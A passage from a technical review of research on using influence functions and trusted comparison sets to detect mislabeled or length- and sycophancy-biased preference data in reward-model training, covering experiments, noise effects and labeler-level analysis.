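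Brevity seems to matter a great deal in the comparisons that scored as most helpful. Min and colleagues print four from the length experiment. In three, the chosen answer is a short question to the user, such as one asking someone with toothache to say more about the situation. In the fourth, it briefly admits that there is little information about an artist. Some of these may be better than the long answers they beat, one of which opens with a peppermint-candy remedy for pain but then doesn't recommend it for toothache. But a reward model trained to prefer such replies could also learn to favor questions when the user needs an answer.

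A developer could avoid some false alarms by choosing trusted pairs whose answers are about equally long. In the two-feature example, a trusted pair of $(1, 0)$ changes the score of the correct but longer pair from +0.23 to −0.16, so the false alarm disappears. But a label that favours the longer of two equally good answers, $(0, 1)$, now scores exactly zero, compared with +0.71 under the concise trusted pair. With a trusted set balanced for length, a developer can therefore find labels that reward worse answers, but not labels that favour the longer of two equally good answers.

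### How many trusted comparisons, and from where?

Min and colleagues also drew smaller trusted sets at random, five for each size, and averaged the AUCs. The average stopped improving at about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy. A small set is enough because the score depends only on the total trusted gradient. In a targeted set, every comparison pushes that gradient the same way on the suspected bias, so 50 of them determine its direction quite well. The sycophancy result is less certain because random draws of 100 from a pool of 171 share more than half their members on average, so the trials differ less than fresh samples would.

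Building even a small trusted set can require sorting through many comparisons. The shorter answer won in 43% of the held-out comparisons, so a developer would need to sort about 116 comparisons to get 50 for the Concise set. The less sycophantic answer won in only 16%, so getting 100 trusted comparisons would require about 630, each of which would first need a sycophancy rating.

The source of the comparisons mattered more than their number. Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate answers for helpfulness. They counted the higher-rated answer as the winner, dropped ties and kept only the pairs in which the shorter answer won. The AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620. The size of the set can't explain the drop, since 50 comparisons from Anthropic's own data were enough.

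The two datasets differ in several ways. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from just "c#" to long instructions with many steps, whereas Anthropic's are mostly plain questions. HelpSteer2's answers also come from a newer model, and its labels come from ratings instead of direct choices. Any of these differences could make the trusted gradients point in directions that the training gradients barely share. The experiment doesn't show which one matters most.

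With trusted comparisons from the wrong source, influence scores lost nearly all of their practical advantage on this task. Their result of 0.620 exceeds the 0.616 for confidence by less than the sampling error. It is below even the lower estimate for the simple length rule, which needs no trusted set or gradients. Min and colleagues say that influence scores remained effective, because 0.620 still beats several baselines.

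Zhang and colleagues ran a milder test, adding 10,000 comparisons from one of two other datasets to their 12,227 trusted ones. They then used the enlarged set to select training data for three small models. Performance rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. Since more than half of each enlarged set still matched the training data, this is weak evidence about what happens when none of the trusted set does.

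### Errors in the trusted set

Trusted labels are often wrong too. People who reread random comparisons from Min and colleagues' data disputed 13 of 100 labels in the length data and 33 of 100 in the sycophancy data. At those rates, about 340 of the 2,629 comparisons in the Concise set and 56 of the 171 in its sycophancy counterpart would be mislabeled, though the rates could differ in these selected subsets.

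Random errors do surprisingly little harm when the trusted set is large. A correctly labelled trusted pair contributes the gradient $-(1-p_t)\,d_t$, and the same pair with its label reversed contributes $p_t\,d_t$. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the average contribution is

$$-(1-\eta)(1-p_t)\,d_t + \eta\,p_t\,d_t = -(1-p_t-\eta)\,d_t.$$

The errors subtract $\eta$ from the factor $1-p_t$, which does the most damage on pairs that the model confidently gets right. If the model gets a pair right with a probability of 0.5, 20% noise lowers the factor from 0.5 to 0.3, and the pair still pushes the right way. If that probability is 0.9, the factor falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and on average the pair pushes the wrong way.

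If most trusted pairs are near toss-ups, their labels give a weaker signal, and the number of comparisons needed for the same precision grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the label noise rate. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. A developer with 12,000 trusted comparisons has enough to compensate, but one with 100 should check the labels.

Zhang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They assume the difference between the wrong and right gradients is random, with no preferred direction, and show that the correlation between noisy and clean scores falls as the error rate rises. Reversed comparisons don't fit that assumption, because the wrong gradient minus the right one is $d_t$ itself, the direction that the trusted pairs are supposed to establish. Wrong labels therefore weaken the signal as well as adding noise to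 it.

They also tested the effect of noise directly. They reversed up to 40% of the trusted labels, selected training data with their two fast proxies, and trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the selected data with DPO. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each trained model's answers to those the same model gave before DPO, counting a tie as half a win.

| Trusted labels reversed | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval |
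|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 83.8% | 86.0% | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| 30% | 80.7% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 79.0% | 80.4% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| Trained on all the data | 77.6% | 78.4% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

With 40% noise in the trusted set, Llama lost more than three quarters of its gain over training on all the data, and Qwen lost about half. Across three benchmarks, including one with 80 prompts, selection with a noisy trusted set beat training on all the data in 23 of 24 cases. The figures for Qwen don't fall steadily as noise increases, which suggests that differences of two or three points between rows may be due to chance.

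One of the two proxies, the implicit reward margin, doesn't use the trusted set, so noise in that set can't affect it. But the margin probably doesn't explain the remaining gain, because selecting by margin alone gave 76.9% for Llama and 61.7% for Qwen on UltraFeedback, close to the results for all the data. A run with half the trusted labels reversed would have been a useful control, because such labels carry no information. If selection still helped, the benefit would have to come from something other than the trusted labels. The experiment measures only the quality of the final model, so it doesn't show how noise affects the detection of wrong labels.

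Systematic errors in the trusted set are more dangerous than random ones because they don't cancel out. Zhang and colleagues used a 20% sample of UltraFeedback as their trusted set and trained on the rest. The labels in both parts come from GPT-4's ratings, so if GPT-4 favours a certain style, the trusted set will have the same bias, and labels that reward the style will look helpful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in several preference datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. In some of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in a non-negligible share of cases. A disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since reward models have biases of their own, but it is an easy way to choose which trusted comparisons to reread.

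An older method is more sensitive to a wrong trusted label. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) look for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make the trained model predict every trusted item correctly, then pass the changed labels to a human expert. An advantage of this method is that it considers the changes together, whereas influence functions score each comparison separately. But one wrong trusted item can make the method change several correct training labels, while an average over many trusted comparisons would dilute the mistake.

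### Can a score fit the trusted set too well?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the comparisons with the most helpful scores overfit the trusted set. They scored 5,000 training comparisons against 3,000 trusted ones, divided them into thirds by score, and continued training a small model on each third. With the most helpful third, the loss on 300 separate test comparisons fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. This can happen if some margins become very large while many others shrink, because increasing an already large margin barely lowers the loss, while a negative margin raises it sharply.

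The pattern shows overfitting, but not necessarily to the trusted set. The comparisons in the top third have gradients that point in similar directions, so training on them alone could push the model too far that way whatever the source of the trusted comparisons. The influence scores also describe the model before the extra training and go out of date as it changes. A better test would also track the loss on the trusted set. If that loss kept falling while the test loss rose, the model would be fitting peculiarities of the trusted comparisons. If both rose, the trusted set would not be the cause. Rather than keep the top third, Zhang and colleagues discard the comparisons with the highest and lowest scores and keep those in between.

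### Random trusted sets, and none at all

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias drew 100 trusted comparisons uniformly at random from the held-out summarisation data, so their scores measure harm to overall performance rather than a particular bias. A random set suits a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data, but it can't expose a bias that most labelers share, because the trusted labels contain the same bias.

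A random set also needs to be larger than a targeted one. In a targeted set of 100, every pair points in the same direction on the suspected bias. In a random set of 100 with the proportions of Anthropic's data, about 57 pairs would favour the longer answer and 43 the shorter. In about one draw in fifteen, most pairs would favour the shorter answer by chance, so two developers with the same training data could reach opposite conclusions about length. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used a single draw. Their 1.5% gain from removing the worst comparisons was not statistically significant, and an imprecise trusted gradient is one possible reason.

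Self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss, can also be used without a trusted set, as Koh and Liang did with spam. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 10% of the training labels were replaced with a random wrong class, and recommends inspecting the examples with the highest self-influence first. A mislabelled example tends to score high because the rest of the data doesn't support its label, so the model has to change more to fit it.

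For a reward model, the size of a comparison's self-influence is $(1-p)^2\,d^\top H^{-1} d$. It is large when the model gives the label a low probability, so it is suitable for finding random labelling errors, but it can fail badly when a bias is widespread. Once a model has learned to prefer long answers, it gives low probability to labels that correctly favour a short answer, and self-influence ranks those comparisons highest. The trusted set makes it possible to distinguish these correct labels from random errors.

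### Building a trusted set

Trusted comparisons should have the same kinds of prompts as the training data and answers from the same models, given the drop to 0.620 with HelpSteer2. The simplest source is a random sample of the dataset, set aside before training. The developer should split this sample by prompt into two parts, one for computing scores and one for evaluation, so that near-identical conversations don't end up in both.

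The next step is to select pairs that oppose the suspected bias, which for length means pairs that the shorter answer won. Someone who can't see the original labels should then reread these pairs with the answers in random order. A pair should be discarded if the rereader disagrees with its label or finds it too close to call. In the random sample from the length data, the rereaders agreed with 69 of 100 labels and called 18 ties. At that rate, 100 confirmed pairs would require about 340 held-out comparisons and 145 rereadings. At a minute each, the rereadings would take about two and a half hours, much less than it takes to inspect the flagged training data.

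Getting enough confirmed trusted pairs is harder for sycophancy. The rereaders agreed with 59 of 100 sycophancy labels, so Min and colleagues' 171 trusted pairs might yield about 100 confirmed ones. That would use up the held-out set and leave no pairs for evaluation.

Cleaning guided by the trusted set is likely to improve results on that set, so the retrained reward model should be tested on a separate evaluation set. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias reserved the rest of their held-out data for evaluation, but Min and colleagues evaluated their retrained reward models on the same comparisons they had used to compute the scores. The evaluation set should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better. Otherwise, a reward model that has gone from favoring long answers to favoring short ones will look like an improvement.

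## Does the method find errors and causes of length preference that nobody planted?

When nobody has planted the faults, there is no list of them to check against, so people have to read the comparisons the detector flags. Min and colleagues did this for both of their datasets. They restored the original labels, trained new reward models, and scored each set of 15,000 comparisons against the concise or the less sycophantic trusted set. People then reread the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and another 100 drawn at random.

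### Rereading the most suspect labels

Four people, including two of the paper's authors, reread the comparisons. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, they were asked to choose the more helpful and honest answer, but they could also call a tie. They saw the two answers in shuffled order and did not know which one the crowdworker had chosen.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Label disputed | Label confirmed | Tie |
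|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy | 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The difference in disputed labels is 34 percentage points for length, with a 95% margin of error of 12 points, and 22 points for sycophancy, with a margin of 13. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The margins account only for random variation in which comparisons were sampled. Other people rereading the comparisons might have judged them differently, and Min and colleagues don't report how many people judged each comparison or how often they agreed.

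In one flagged comparison, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The crowdworker chose an answer that recommends an app for getting a jump-start and explains which buttons to press. The rejected answer, about a quarter as long, suggests calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. Few people would defend that label. The sycophancy examples are less clear. In one, the user looks up which of two banks is older and reports that the assistant was right. In the chosen reply, the assistant thanks the user warmly for checking, while in the rejected one it says only that it is glad to have cleared the matter up. Whether that label is wrong is largely a matter of taste.

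Although the answers were shuffled to hide the labels, the rereaders could still see which answer was longer. If the longer answer had won in nearly all of the 100 flagged comparisons, as it had in the three that Min and colleagues print, a rereader who likes short answers would disagree with many of the labels without seeing them. A better control would be random comparisons that the longer answer had won. Two of the rereaders also knew what the experiment was meant to show. Min and colleagues didn't have anyone reread the 100 comparisons that a simpler detector, such as the reward model's confidence, ranked highest, so the check can't show whether influence scores find more of the natural errors than such a detector does.

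The verdicts on the flagged comparisons are also close to an even split. Excluding ties, the rereaders disagreed with 55% of the length labels and 60% of the sycophancy labels, where random choices would disagree with 50%. Perhaps half of these labels are mistakes, or perhaps reasonable people disagree about many of the pairs. The rereaders called about as many ties in the flagged group as in the random one, which is slight evidence against the second explanation. By these verdicts, a developer who reversed all 100 flagged length labels would correct 47 and introduce 38 errors.

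The check covers only the top 0.7% of the ranking. If 13% of the labels in the length data are wrong, there are about 1,950 bad labels, and the check found 47 of them. Nobody has reread comparisons from the middle of the ranking or the helpful end, so the share of natural errors that the method can recover is unknown.

### How many labels are wrong to begin with?

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias motivate their work with an estimate that 20–40% of the data used to align language models with human preferences is noisy. They cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collects noise rates from earlier work instead of measuring them. Only one of those rates is for human labelers, 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. The others are for preferences from AI judges or reward models.

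This matters because researchers normally grade reward models against human labels. On TL;DR, the summarisation data that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used, reward models disagree with the human labels 21–27% of the time. That figure includes the models' own mistakes, so it doesn't measure how many of the labels are wrong.

Even between two people, the rate of disagreement is not the rate of error. If each of them independently picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

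$$2e(1-e).$$

A disagreement rate of 19% then implies that each person errs about 11% of the time, and a rate of 37% implies about 24%. Min and colleagues' random samples are newer and come from Anthropic's data. Excluding ties, the rereaders disputed 16% of the length labels and 36% of the sycophancy labels, which gives error rates of about 9% and 23%. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that every pair has a right answer.

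The error rates in the two samples differ by more than chance would explain, even though both samples come from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so a single error rate for "preference data" means little. The sycophancy set compares answers from later models, which may be closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

Additional noise does more harm when the noise rate is already high. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the ground truth, corrupted its preferences at chosen rates, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on them with DPO. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before training. Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% it lowered the rate by 20 to 30. Training still helped at 45% noise. The three kinds of noise they tried did not differ significantly in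 effect at a given rate. None of the three was a bias such as a preference for length, so we can't assume the result holds for errors that all favour the same sort of answer.

Wang and colleagues found another kind of unplanted fault in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset of 77,012 comparisons. Their scores for 2,504 of the comparisons (3.25%) were identical to the last digit, because truncation had cut the texts off before the end of the prompt and left the chosen and rejected versions the same. An influence function would also give these comparisons identical scores of exactly zero, since the margin between two identical texts is always zero and so is its gradient. That would put them in the middle of the ranking, where a person looking for harmful labels would never reach them, but a search for repeated scores would find them immediately.

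### How a small skew becomes a rule

Reward models also learn to prefer long answers when nobody has tampered with the labels. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an ordinary reward model trained on Anthropic's data scored 4,000 answers from a language model, and the scores rose strongly with length. Yet the longer answer won only 57% of Min and colleagues' held-out comparisons from the same source.

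Suppose a reward model could see only which of two answers is longer, and gave the longer one an extra reward of $w$. If the longer answer wins 57% of the training comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when $\sigma(w) = 0.57$, so

$$w = \log\frac{0.57}{0.43} = 0.28.$$

This is a perfectly accurate estimate of probability, but a ranking depends only on which score is higher, and the longer answer always scores higher. A tendency that held in 57% of the labels therefore decides every case. Training a chatbot against these scores rewards it for lengthening every answer.

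A real reward model also learns other features, and these compete with length. Let $s_L$ be the standard deviation that length contributes to the scores and $s_O$ the standard deviation from everything else. If the two are independent, the correlation between length and reward is

$$\frac{s_L}{\sqrt{s_L^2 + s_O^2}}.$$

The correlation is already 0.71 when the contributions are equal, so a small weight on length can produce a strong correlation if the model has learned little else.

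In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer won in three datasets, and how strongly length correlated with reward in models trained on them. They trained each reward model from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which software generated both the answers and the labels. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues then changed the training data in several ways. The table gives the average correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

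| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.72 (61.5%) | 0.55 (70%) | 0.67 (80%) |
| Balanced for length | −0.13 (52.6%) | −0.09 (61.9%) | 0.62 (73.1%) |
| Low-confidence comparisons only | 0.67 (58.8%) | 0.31 (59.5%) | 0.57 (77.2%) |
| Mismatched answers added | 0.35 (62.5%) | 0.37 (72.6%) | 0.43 (80%) |

WebGPT has the smallest skew and the strongest correlation. It also has the lowest accuracy, which fits the idea that length dominates when a model has learned little else. More direct support comes from the last row, where Singhal and colleagues added comparisons in which the rejected answer belonged to a different prompt. These comparisons teach the model to check whether an answer is relevant and have no particular connection with length, but the correlation on WebGPT fell by half and accuracy rose slightly.

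They also tracked the margin of each training comparison from one pass over the data to the next. Most margins stayed near zero. When the model did become confident, it mostly favored the longer answer. The longer answer had won most of the comparisons with large positive margins. In nearly all of those with large negative margins, the model confidently preferred a longer answer that had lost. A detector based on confidence or self-influence would flag this last group.

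The learned preference carries over to the chatbot. Training with PPO lengthened the average answer on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training and found that only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from higher scores at the same length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

### Ranking comparisons by their effect on a length gap

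The usual influence score measures harm to the trusted set, which mixes length with everything else that distinguishes the trusted answers. A developer who wants to know where the length preference came from can measure it directly. Take a prompt with a long and a short answer of equal content, and call the difference between their rewards the length gap:

$$G = r(x, y_{\text{long}}) - r(x, y_{\text{short}}).$$

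A reward model without a length preference would have a gap of about zero, averaged over many such prompts. In the influence formula, $G$ can simply replace the trusted loss, which gives training comparison $z$ the score

$$I_G(z) = -\nabla G^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z) = (1-p)\,\nabla G^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m.$$

A positive score now means that the comparison strengthens the preference for long answers. If the gap is already positive, the comparisons at the top of this ranking contribute most to it. A developer who has stored compressed training gradients needs to compute only one new gradient, that of the average gap.

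In the model with two features, quality and length, an answer of equal quality that is one unit longer gives $\nabla G = (0, 1)$. The length weight is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. With both weights equally easy to move, as in the first version of the example, the scores are:

| Training pair | $d$ (quality, length) | $1-p$ | Effect on the length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, equal length | (1, 0) | 0.27 | 0 |
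| Flipped toward length | (−1, 1) | 0.62 | +3.11 |
| Correct, and longer | (1, 2) | 0.12 | +1.19 |
| Correct, and shorter | (1, −1) | 0.38 | −1.89 |

Building the long and short answers is harder than the algebra. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes one way to do it with grade-school mathematics questions, which can be answered correctly in very few words or in several hundred. The researchers had a language model expand correct answers to an average of 477 words and compared the rewards. One older reward model, built on DeBERTa, favoured the verbose versions, but some state-of-the-art models penalised them. Because a model may be biased towards short answers, a developer should measure the gap before looking for its causes. Mathematics is also a special case, since an expanded solution may explain steps that some readers want, and then the two answers differ in content as well as length.

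Nobody appears to have published this exact calculation for a reward model. Wang and colleagues come closest, using a sampling-based relative of the influence function. They trained a reward model on the Skywork data, starting from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. To measure the bias, they used RM-Bench, a test in which a right and a wrong answer to the same question each appear in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the Hard ones. The model was right on 87.6% of Easy comparisons and only 42.4% of Hard ones, so style often outweighed correctness.

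Wang and colleagues then estimated how each training comparison affects the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They computed a new weight for each training comparison to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. In effect, they ranked the training comparisons by how much they contribute to a style gap. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 5.3% of training comparisons whose weights became negative.

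Retraining with the new weights tested whether the attribution was right. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, which narrowed the gap between them from 45 points to 17. The weights therefore capture something that causes the preference. Hard accuracy rose most on chat questions, by 36 points, and hardly changed on coding questions, so the reweighting didn't correct whatever makes the model favour elaborate answers about code.

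The researchers took their target from RM-Bench and also measured success on it, so the result is partly circular, though the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by only 1.4 points. Without being recalculated, the same weights also reduced the bias of Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and, to some extent, that of a Llama model, which is good evidence that they reflect the data and not just one training run.

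### Correct labels as causes

The two-feature example also shows why a ranking by length gap may not trace the length preference to a labeling mistake. Suppose a training set of 15,000 pairs contains 100 of the flipped pairs and 1,000 pairs in which the better answer was also longer. The flipped pairs rank first, with a total score of 311, but the 1,000 correct pairs total 1,192 and so account for nearly four fifths of the upward push.

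Removing all the flipped pairs would lower the length gap by an estimated 0.02, from 0.50 to 0.48. Removing the correct pairs too would lower it by another 0.08, to 0.40, so most of the gap would remain. It would also lower the weight on quality by 0.04, because the model learned about quality from them. A developer who read the top 100 pairs would find 100 real errors and could easily conclude, wrongly, that they explained the length preference.

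Another reason not to read the scores as shares of the blame is that when training has reached the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the comparisons add up to zero, and so do their effects on the gap. The scores show how the gap would change if some comparisons counted for more or less, not how much of the existing gap is due to each comparison.

In real data, too, the preference for length seems to come from many comparisons. Singhal and colleagues retrained the WebGPT model on roughly half the data, keeping the comparisons on which the model had been least confident. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, whereas removing the other comparisons should have ended the preference if a few blatant ones had caused it. They also balanced the data by dropping comparisons until long and short winners were equally common at each size of length difference.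 This removed the preference on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it left the correlation at 0.62. Since the balanced RLCD data no longer favoured longer answers by this count, the model must have picked up the preference from something that goes along with length, and no single comparison would look responsible.

Wang and colleagues' weights are also only weakly related to length. A comparison tended to lose weight when its chosen answer had more words than the rejected one, with a correlation of −0.23. In a straight-line fit, the difference in length explains about 5% of the variation in the weights. Some comparisons with very large differences in length kept an ordinary weight.

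The researchers also found one concentrated cause. The new weights badly damaged the model's judgment on sensitive questions that an assistant ought to answer. On the Easy comparisons of this type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The right response in these comparisons is a full answer and the wrong one is often a brief refusal, so the researchers searched the training data for comparisons with the same pattern. They found 2,112, or 2.8% of the total, and an experiment that treated these comparisons differently confirmed that they largely accounted for the damage. Their labels are correct by any ordinary standard, but they also teach the model that longer is better, so a method that looks for causes of length preference will counteract them.

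People may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that thorough explanations with evidence usually get higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. It leaves open whether an unbiased reward model's scores would still correlate with length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that separates the two cases. A feature such as length is spurious if, once the prompt and all the other features of the answer are fixed, it gives no further information about the answer's true quality. Preference data alone often can't show whether length is spurious, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, including some that reward length for itself and some that reward the detail that usually comes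 with it. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, so a developer has to find or construct answers that are long but not detailed, or detailed but not long.

### Finding the feature without influence scores

The quickest diagnosis uses only the labels, counting how often the longer answer wins. This takes seconds and revealed a skew toward longer answers in all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. But the size of the skew didn't correctly rank the datasets by how strongly reward models learned to prefer longer answers, since WebGPT had the smallest skew and the strongest learned preference.

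The next step is to measure what the reward model itself responds to. Lamparth and colleagues define a model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear fit to its scores. If $\Phi$ is the list of an answer's features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, the reliance is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

where the averages run over some collection of answers. Fitting all the features together matters because they tend to occur together. In Wang and colleagues' data, a bulleted list in the chosen answer seemed to lower a comparison's weight, with a correlation of −0.07. Among the 17,029 comparisons whose answers differed by fewer than 30 words, the correlation was practically zero. Lists had looked important only because answers with lists are longer.

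The fit can only measure features that someone has already thought of, and its coefficients depend on which answers go into the averages. A reward model can show no reliance on length across a benchmark's answers but considerable reliance across the answers a trained chatbot later writes.

Counterfactual pairs, in which one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, avoid part of this problem. The padded mathematics answers and RM-Bench's three styles are examples. If the reward rises when only the style has changed, the reward model is responding to style, and no statistical adjustment is needed. This holds only if the rewriting changes nothing else, and a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also add facts or mistakes.

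SteerRM, a 2026 method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, compares counterfactual pairs of answers, with and without formatting, to find which features inside a reward model respond to formatting. It identifies these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. SteerRM then suppresses the formatting features whenever the model scores an answer. It needs no training data or retraining. Its best result in the main tests was a gain of 10.3 points on the Hard comparisons. When it took its pairs from RM-Bench itself, the gain was 13.2, close to Wang and colleagues' 14.2, though the reward models differ.

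None of these methods connects the preference to particular training comparisons. Anyone who knows that length is the problem could still give less weight to comparisons that the longer answer won. Wang and colleagues tried this, using length alone and scaling the weights to match their own reweighting. It overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more than theirs did.

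## Can influence scores identify a biased labeler and correct the habit?

A labeler who prefers long answers will make the same kind of mistake many times. Correcting the worst comparisons one by one won't stop the labeler from repeating it in the next batch. If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can combine the influence scores by labeler, which may reveal a habit too weak to detect in any single comparison.

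### From comparisons to labelers

The simplest summary is the average score of a labeler's comparisons. For labeler $j$, who made $n_j$ of them, it is

$$\bar I_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in j} I(z_i).$$

A labeler's average influence score describes the habit, while the sum of the scores estimates the labeler's total effect on the trusted-set loss. Suppose one labeler made 2,000 comparisons with an average score of +0.05, and another made 100 with an average of +0.39. The second has the worse habit, but the first has the larger sum, 100 against 39.

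Min and colleagues' length experiment gives an idea of how fast evidence of a labeler's bias builds up. If the scores of flipped and clean comparisons are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.80 means that flipped comparisons score 1.19 standard deviations higher on average. A labeler who judged by length alone would reverse about a third of their labels, as the planted bias did. If their other labels score like anyone else's, their average will be 0.39 standard deviations above an unbiased labeler's. A labeler who let length decide only one comparison in five would reverse 6.6% of their labels, and their average would be 0.08 standard deviations above. The table shows each labeler's chance of averaging higher than an unbiased labeler with the same number of comparisons.

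| Comparisons per labeler | Length decides every comparison | Length decides one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 79% | 57% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 71% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Picking the worst labeler out of a large group takes more evidence, because some unbiased labelers will have high averages by chance. With 227 labelers, a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false accusation near 5%. A labeler with the strong habit would typically reach that threshold after about 80 comparisons, and one with the weak habit after about 2,000.

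Averaging influence scores over more comparisons reduces only the noise that varies between comparisons. If a small trusted set happens to favour short answers, the score of every comparison by a labeler who likes detail contains the same error, and averaging 1,000 scores doesn't remove it.

Labelers with few comparisons need particular care. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of 227 labelers without using influence scores. Most of those who looked extremely unreliable had labelled very few comparisons. A standard remedy is to move each labeler's average score towards the average for all labelers, keeping only a fraction $n_j/(n_j+k)$ of the distance. Here $n_j$ is the number of comparisons the labeler made, and $k$ is the variance of scores within one labeler's work divided by the variance of the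 true averages between labelers. If $k$ is 100, a labeler with 10 comparisons keeps 9% of the distance and one with 400 keeps 80%.

Labelers may also have worked on different prompts. Someone who handled mostly medical questions could have a high average score because the reward model is poor at medicine. A developer can adjust for this by subtracting the average score of other people's comparisons on the same topic, but the cleanest test uses pairs that several people have labelled. In the two-feature example, a labeler who chose the worse, longer answer scored +2.35. A second labeler who chose the other answer would score −1.43, and the difference, 3.78, is the relabelling score for that pair. When two labelers agree, the pair contributes the same amount to both, so the difficulty of the prompts doesn't affect the comparison between them.

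These averages have no absolute meaning. When training has reached its minimum, the effects of all the comparisons cancel, so the labelers' totals add up to zero. Unless every total is exactly zero, at least one labeler will appear harmful, even if all of them are excellent.

### Why one labeler's scores don't simply add up

Adding a labeler's scores gives only a first-order estimate of what removing all their work would do. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted shift in the parameters when all of a labeler's comparisons go. A better estimate of the change in trusted loss is

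$$\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^\top \Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_{\text{trusted}}\,\Delta,$$

where $H_{\text{trusted}}$ is the Hessian of the trusted loss. The first term is the sum of the separate effects. The second, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, contains an interaction for every pair of comparisons. For a linear reward model, their formula for logistic regression makes the interaction between comparisons $a$ and $b$ proportional to

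$$(1-p_a)(1-p_b)\;d_a^\top H^{-1} H_{\text{trusted}} H^{-1} d_b.$$

The interaction term for a pair of comparisons is positive when the two push the weights in similar directions, and comparisons that reflect the same habit tend to do this. A labeler with 400 comparisons has 79,800 such pairs. If the comparisons all push the same way, doubling their number doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Where the trusted loss curves upward, the second term is positive, so the plain sum exaggerates the benefit of removing the labeler.

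A second error can work in the opposite direction. Suppose the 984 copies of the flipped pair in the two-feature example all came from one labeler. Adding their scores gives a predicted drop of 0.154 in the trusted loss if they are removed. The trusted loss flattens as its margin grows, so the predicted shift in the weights would lower it by only 0.135. But removing the comparisons also lowers the curvature of the training loss, so each weight moves by 0.24 instead of the predicted 0.20. With both corrections, the trusted loss falls by 0.156. The two errors almost cancel in this example, so correcting only the first would make the estimate worse, but they may not cancel with real comparisons.

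Heo and colleagues tested their correction on groups of similar examples, retraining small models from scratch without each group. They used six combinations of dataset and model, including handwritten digits and small photographs. The plain sum's rank correlation with the real effects of removing the groups ranged from strong to almost zero. Their correction raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Adding an older correction for how the parameters respond either made little difference or made the results worse.

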